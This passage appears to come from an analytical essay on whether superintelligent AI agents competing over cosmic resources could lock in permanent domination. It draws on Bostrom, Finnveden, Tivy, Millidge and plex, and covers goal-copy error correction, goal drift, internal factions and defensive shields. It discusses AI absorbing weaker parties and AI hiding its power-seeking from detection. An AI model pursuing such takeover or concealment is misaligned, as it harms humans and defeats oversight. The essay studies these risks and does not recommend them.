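If expansion is easy and selection strongly favours it, someone should perhaps have reached Earth already. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes from millions of galaxies could have arrived by now. In *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026), Kipping argues that the absence of such probes sharply limits how common aggressive, self-propagating technology can be. The main parameters of his model are how often galaxies produce these probes, how fast the probes spread, and when they first appear (Centauri Dreams, *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem*, 2026).

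A rough version ignores the expansion of the universe. If there are n galaxies per unit of volume, each starts a wave of probes at a rate λ, the waves travel at speed u, and the first could have begun a time τ ago, the expected number that have reached us is

(π/3)λnu³τ⁴.

If waves of settlement spread at half the speed of light and started five billion years ago, fewer than about one large galaxy in five million can have launched one, because otherwise one would probably have reached us. The absence of a wave here is weaker evidence than it looks, since people could hardly have evolved in a place that one had already taken over. It also doesn't show whether intelligent life is rare or just rarely expands.

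*The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) proposes that civilisations may be unable to sustain exponential growth, while slower-growing ones persist. That could reverse the result for A and B. If A grows by 10 per cent a year but loses half its holdings in a collapse once every 38 years on average, it no longer has a long-run advantage over B, which grows by a steady 8 per cent. A superintelligence should be better than human societies at avoiding such collapses, though nobody has shown that it could avoid them all.

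### Whether kinder agents can survive

Bostrom's 2004 paper is about how competition affects everything other than growth. In one scenario, people who have copied their minds onto computers hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised modules, because those who don't are less efficient. In the end, no conscious being may be left. In the other, workers remain conscious but do nothing except work. Bostrom doesn't claim that either will happen, but he sees no strong reason to think they won't.

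He argues that a local power can't escape this by controlling its own population, because selection then takes place between powers. B might ban any growth that comes at its humans' expense, but A would outgrow it. B might foresee this and abandon its humans before it had lost anything. In his view, only a singleton, which has no outside competitors, could control evolution for long.

Aggression plays only a small part in this argument. Bostrom worries that the more efficient agents would rob the others, but he thinks some of the less efficient might survive even an all-out war by joining the winning side, if minds could verifiably commit permanently to an alliance. Even if everyone respected property rights, the faster growers would get the territory that nobody owned.

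Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* examines the danger of an "evolutionary future", one that competition produces and almost nobody would have chosen. A world government could prevent it, as could strong coordination among many powers. A strong defensive advantage, such as an impregnable defence, could also prevent it without a singleton, because an agent that can safely ignore its competitors doesn't have to copy them. If there is a 70 per cent chance of no world government, a 60 per cent chance of no strong coordination given that, and a 50 per cent chance of no strong defensive advantage given both, the chance that all three are missing is 21 per cent. If an evolutionary future is inevitable without them, its probability is at least that high.

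Assadi's historical example is the Andaman Islanders. Farmers displaced hunter-gatherers from most of the good land on the major continents, but the sea kept them from remote islands until sailing improved. The example also shows how little an agent protected in this way may end up with, since farmers got nearly everything else. Today the Indian government forbids outsiders to approach the most isolated group, so that group now depends on the government's protection as well as on distance.

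B could do better by competing first and pursuing its other goals later, a strategy Assadi traces to Carl Shulman and Paul Christiano. If B reinvested everything until unowned resources ran out, it would match A's 10 per cent growth and finish with half the total instead of 19 per cent. In the thousandfold case this would take about 72 years, after which B would have more than two and a half times as much to spend on its humans.

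In the meantime, B could give a billion people 10 kilowatts each, about four times today's average energy use, with 1 per cent of its 10^15 watts. If B reinvested the other 99 per cent and grew by 9.9 per cent a year, it would still end up with about 48 per cent. This works only if the population stays the same. Bostrom points out that minds on computers could copy themselves in days, which would soon use up any fixed budget.

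Assadi is unsure whether the final balance of technology will favour defence, or whether agents will be willing to give up so much now for such distant benefits. The wait might last a century if A and B are dividing a solar system, but it could be far longer at the frontier Hanson describes, which keeps moving as long as unclaimed galaxies are within reach. The expansion of the universe will eventually put groups of galaxies out of one another's reach, but only after tens of billions of years. B's colonies behind the frontier could stop competing much sooner, once everything around them had an owner, if their shields held.

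## Whether the domination would last

Suppose A has absorbed every outsider and everything within reach has an owner. This domination is permanent only if A's defence holds, A's goals stay the same, and no new independent agent appears. Any one of these conditions can fail while the others hold. If A's goals changed from making paperclips to making staples, its shield would still work and the outsiders would still be gone. If B's humans built a new superintelligence inside B's shield, A would lose nothing, but there would be four independent powers instead of three.

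A can't prevent the second of these changes, because it would have to break into B. B could also give the newcomer territory and a shield of its own. If it did this once every 10,000 years on average, there would be about a hundred new powers after a million years. A reader of the newsletter from Forethought, a research organisation, thinks at least some immortal agents would probably want to create beings unlike themselves. Keeping newcomers out therefore depends on B and C as well as on A.

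### Goals that don't wear out

"Lock-in" is the idea that advanced AI could make a society stable for billions of years. Holden Karnofsky had argued that this century may be the most important in history. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he listed lock-in among the weak points of his case and called his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman made a much fuller case in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022, hosted by Forethought). They argue that artificial general intelligence would make it technically feasible to preserve a detailed set of goals without losing any information, and to build institutions that competently pursued those goals for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

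Human regimes change because rulers die, their successors want something else, and soldiers disobey. An AI doesn't age, so it needs no successor. It can store copies of its goals in several places and repair a damaged copy from the others. Its police and inspectors can be copies of itself, with no separate goals that would lead them to stage a coup. If the stored goals don't clearly cover a case, it can restart its original version and ask it.

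Finnveden and colleagues suppose that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and enable it to defend itself. A has no such backing, but its shield gives it the same protection for as long as the shield holds.

To see how well error correction can work, suppose A keeps three copies of its goals and compares them once a day. Each copy has an independent one-in-a-million chance of becoming corrupted between checks, and A replaces any copy that the other two outvote. The vote can fail only if at least two copies go bad on the same day, which has a probability of about

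3 × (10⁻⁶)² = 3 × 10⁻¹².

A billion years contain about 3.65 × 10¹¹ days, so A should expect about one failure in that time. With five copies, at least three have to go bad on the same day for A to fail. The probability of that on any given day is about 10 × (10⁻⁶)³ = 10⁻¹⁷, so the expected number of failures in a billion years falls to about 0.000004.

The sum assumes that the copies fail independently. A faulty repair program, or an intruder who has found a flaw in the software, could corrupt all of them at once. The last column of the table adds a one-in-a-billion chance each day of such a shared fault.

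| Copies | Expected failures in a billion years, independent faults only | With shared faults added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 365,000 | 365,000 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 366 |
| 5 | 0.000004 | 365 |

Once shared faults are included, going from three copies to five makes almost no difference. A would do better to make the copies less alike, by storing them on different hardware and checking them with separately written programs. But the enforcers are loyal because they are alike, so A can't vary them much without risking that loyalty.

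### Knowing what the goals mean

A could preserve every word of its goals and still misread them. In *God Hates Singletons*, a 2023 essay in the magazine Palladium, Wolf Tivy argues that any successful set of values changes the world until its own concepts no longer fit it. His example is liberty in America, which he thinks was clear enough in the eighteenth century but has become ambiguous because it succeeded. An AI that protects humans would face the same problem when it had to decide whether a scanned copy of a brain was a human.

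If A has to make one such decision every century, it will make ten million in a billion years. To have a 90 per cent chance of making no lasting mistake in that time, it must keep the risk in each decision to about one in a hundred million. Voting among copies helps little if they all reason the same way. Restarting the original version helps only if it can understand the question. Even then, whoever explains the new facts to it can influence its answer.

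Simple goals should survive this better than complicated ones. A only wants more matter and energy, and only a strange discovery in physics could confuse it about what those are. B has to keep deciding what is good for a billion people whose lives and bodies may change beyond recognition. If goals drift through misinterpretation, B's are probably more at risk than A's.

### Distant copies

In a keynote talk at a San Diego workshop in December 2025, Millidge discussed how the speed of light limits unified rule. He estimates that a mind the size of a Dyson sphere would have one thought every few minutes. That rate is too high if the sphere is as wide as Earth's orbit, because a signal would need nearly 17 minutes to cross it.

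A colony at Proxima Centauri that sends a question home waits about eight and a half years for the answer. If it thinks at 60 times human speed, it has the equivalent of more than 500 years to consider its position in the meantime. An exchange with Andromeda takes 5 million years. A therefore has to send out copies or successors that can run a colony alone, and Millidge concludes that the size of A's territory depends on how long they keep A's goals. He adds that an AI might not bother to send a probe it expected to diverge. But A could still have a reason to send one, because B might otherwise take the star.

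The danger of divergence depends partly on how A expands. Suppose each colony founds the next one 10 light-years further on, so that crossing the Milky Way takes 10,000 steps. If each step carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a lasting change in goals, only about one in 22,000 lines of colonies gets across with its goals unchanged. If the chance is one in a million, 99 per cent do. A could avoid this chain of copying by launching every probe from home with the same stored goals, although each probe would still have to govern itself after it landed.

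Neighbouring colonies could also compare their goals by radio and vote, as the three copies do. But a colony whose goals have changed won't want to be repaired, and it has A's shield technology. If nobody can break its defences, A can't force it to change back. A could build a secret way into every colony's shield, but B might find it, and then none of the colonies would be safe.

### Parts that compete with the whole

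Tivy thinks that even an agent in one place would eventually split into factions. The branches of a government have conflicting interests even when they agree on ultimate values, and he expects the same of an AI's data centres. Some disagreements about strategy can't be settled by calculation, so the agent has to build both options and see which works. The options then compete for resources. An outside enemy gives the factions a reason to cooperate, but a world ruler has no such enemy, so each faction tries to become independent of the others. For this reason, Tivy calls taking over the world "fatal".

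A isn't a world ruler, since B and C still exist. But if its shield is impregnable, it has almost as little to fear from them as a world ruler would, so the argument should apply to A too.

The evidence that such a system would fall apart is mixed. Tivy relies heavily on the examples of human minds and governments, none of which can inspect or copy themselves exactly. He also cites several mathematical results, including Gödel's incompleteness theorems and the halting problem, as signs that no reasoning system can fully predict its own behaviour. These results rule out some general guarantees, but they don't show that any particular system will fall apart. For example, no program can decide for every possible program whether it will stop, but engineers can prove that many particular programs do.

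Researchers at MIRI tried to design an agent that would provably keep its goals, and Tivy reports that they gave up without succeeding. Their failure is a good reason to doubt any promise that A will last forever, but A could last for a very long time without such a proof.

A related disagreement appears in *2025 10 20 conversation with plex* (plex and Tang, 2025). Audrey Tang is a former digital minister of Taiwan, and plex has worked in AI safety for about a decade. Tang hopes for something like symbiogenesis, in which a larger organism takes in a smaller one and the two continue as a single organism. Mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy, began as separate bacteria. Tang suggests that such a union may be more stable than a partnership between separate beings, which tends to end with one of them in control.

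In plex's view, competition would make the smaller partner irrelevant. Human input would only slow the larger agents down, so those that took the least notice of humans would win. plex bases this argument on convergent consequentialism, the tendency of capable minds to become planners that choose actions for their long-run results. A planner that sees further ahead can steer towards situations that give it even more influence. plex therefore expects any limit on an agent's ambitions to wear away unless something maintains it.

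plex takes an example from Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which benevolent AIs called Minds run spaceships full of people. Suppose the Minds competed for power under a rule that each ship must carry 100,000 conscious humans. According to plex, the ships would end up with whatever version of human life used the fewest resources. Only a system at the top that punished defectors could prevent this, and plex thinks it is much easier for an AI to hide how power-seeking it is than for others to detect it.

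The same thing could happen among the parts of A. Suppose one unit starts with a millionth of A's computers, and its share relative to the rest grows by 1 per cent a year because it quietly favours itself. It will control half of A's computers after about 1,400 years. If A restores every unit and its resources to their original state once a century, the unit's share never exceeds about three millionths. The slow growth is easy to reverse, as long as the inspectors notice it and haven't been corrupted themselves.

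Millidge compares such a unit to a cancer, in which cells that should serve the body begin reproducing for themselves. Cancer is a serious danger to large organisms, but it doesn't doom them. Elephants have far more cells than humans and seem to die of cancer less often. A also has an advantage over any animal because it can check each of its parts against a stored original.

If a power-seeking unit took over A, the outsiders would gain little, because it would want more resources, as A already does. The same process inside B could end B's care for its humans, and no shield would stop a threat from inside. In the discussion with plex, Tang says policing rogue actors becomes "almost trivially solvable" if defence has the advantage. That may be true of rogues outside a community, but plex is also worried about the community's own AI.

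### Whether competition would make A kinder

A's goals might also change for the better. Millidge spends much of his talk arguing that some values besides the desire to win survive competition. Plankton species compete fiercely for the same sunlight in much the same water, yet no single species has replaced the others. One reason is frequency-dependent selection. When a species becomes very common, other species gain by evolving ways to exploit or resist it, so its advantage shrinks.

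He thinks human kindness also came from competition. Groups that cooperated defeated people who fought alone, and anger helped these groups by driving members to punish cheats. He expects competing AIs to develop similar values under certain conditions, including roughly equal power, something to gain from cooperation, a memory of past dealings, and an inability to calculate the best move in every case. The last condition matters because a mind that could foresee every consequence would steal whenever stealing benefited it, whereas a mind with limited computing power does better with a rule such as "don't steal".

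A, B and C may meet enough of these conditions to deal honestly with one another, but A and the outsiders don't, because their power is so unequal. Several commenters on the talk made a similar objection. One distinguished caring about a friend for the friend's own sake from cooperating only as long as it is useful, and another pointed to what humans have done to other species. Millidge answered that competition can produce goodness but doesn't always, and accepted that cooperation among AIs might not include humans.

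Joe Carlsmith is more pessimistic, arguing in a talk that good values may be unable to compete with a "locust-like" pursuit of growth and power for their own sake. But this selection among separate agents should weaken once every agent has a shield and nothing is left to claim. A would then be under little pressure to become kinder or crueller.

Even so, a merger could still end the separation between A, B and C. Millidge suspects that all multipolar orders may drift towards a singleton, because agents can join one and nobody gets out again. If the three had a one-in-10,000 chance each year of merging, they would almost certainly have done so after 100,000 years. But if Tivy is right that large agents fall apart, the merger wouldn't be final. Let m be the yearly chance that separate agents merge and s the yearly chance that the merged agent splits. In the long run, the fraction of the time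 they spend merged is

m/(m + s).

If the agents merged after 10,000 years on average and split again after 1,000, they would be one agent only about 9 per cent of the time. Millidge mentions slime moulds, whose cells gather into one body to reproduce and then disperse again. After each split, a larger fragment might absorb any that lacked a shield, just as A absorbed the others.

### New discoveries and alien visitors

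So far A's shield has held, but it could fail if someone discovered a new way to attack it. C, which does nothing but mathematics, might find a quick method of breaking the encryption that A relies on. C could publish the method, so that everyone could try to replace their encryption immediately, or keep it secret and read A's messages before A knew to replace its encryption.

Whether the shield can last forever depends on whether discoveries that could break it run out. If the chance of such a discovery stays at 1 per cent per century, the shield has a 37 per cent chance of surviving 10,000 years and practically no chance of surviving a million. If the chance starts at 1 per cent but halves every century, because less remains to be found, the risks over all future centuries add up to 2 per cent, so the shield has about a 98 per cent chance of never failing.

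But the shield could last forever only if the risk fell fast enough. If the risk were 1 per cent in the first century, a half of 1 per cent in the second, a third of 1 per cent in the third and so on, the shield would have about a 91 per cent chance of lasting a million years. It would still fail eventually, because the total risk would keep growing without limit. Nobody knows which pattern the risk would follow. Technology at the limits of physics should be much safer than technology that is still improving, but A would find it hard to know that it had reached those limits.

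An alien civilisation could be a threat even if technology had stopped improving. A's shield is impregnable only to existing rivals, and A might have to face a newcomer with the resources of a million galaxies. If the aliens had reached the same limits of technology, they would bring more weapons than A had faced before, but not better ones. Distance would also help A, as in Millidge's war between galaxies, although he assumed that the two sides had about equal resources. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk guesses that there is about an 80 per cent chance that defence has the advantage in space combat, but doesn't estimate how large the advantage would be.

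The aliens might also prefer to trade. Whatever they wanted, A's victims could hope for little from them. First contact might come hundreds of millions of years after A had taken everything, and an alien that defeated A would have no obvious reason to restore the people who had lived there.

### When regions lose contact

The expansion of the universe will eventually end this danger for much of A's territory. The expansion is speeding up, and astronomers call the unknown cause dark energy. If dark energy keeps its present strength, the distance between far-apart galaxies will come to grow by a fixed percentage in each period, like money earning compound interest. At some point it grows so fast that a signal from one can never catch up with the other. For two regions that are now d billion light-years apart, this happens after roughly

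17.5 × ln(17.5/d)

billion years. Regions a billion light-years apart lose contact after about 50 billion years, and regions 100 million light-years apart after about 90 billion. Gravity holds smaller groups of galaxies together, so the Milky Way and Andromeda will stay within reach of each other. Astronomers aren't certain that dark energy is constant, and if it weakened enough, these separations might never happen.

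After the separation, neither region can attack the other, whatever technology either develops. If B holds a distant group of galaxies by then, its humans there are permanently safe from A without a shield. A's distant colonies are equally safe from A's enemies. This is stronger protection than any defence an agent could build, because it doesn't depend on how many resources an attacker has.

But A also loses the ability to give its colonies orders, repair them or compare their goals with its own. Each colony would be an independent ruler even if it went on wanting exactly what A wants, and some might later change their goals or break up. A would never find out if a colony then let new agents grow up inside its borders. If a colony instead went on destroying every newcomer, nobody beyond its own group of galaxies could ever come to help them.
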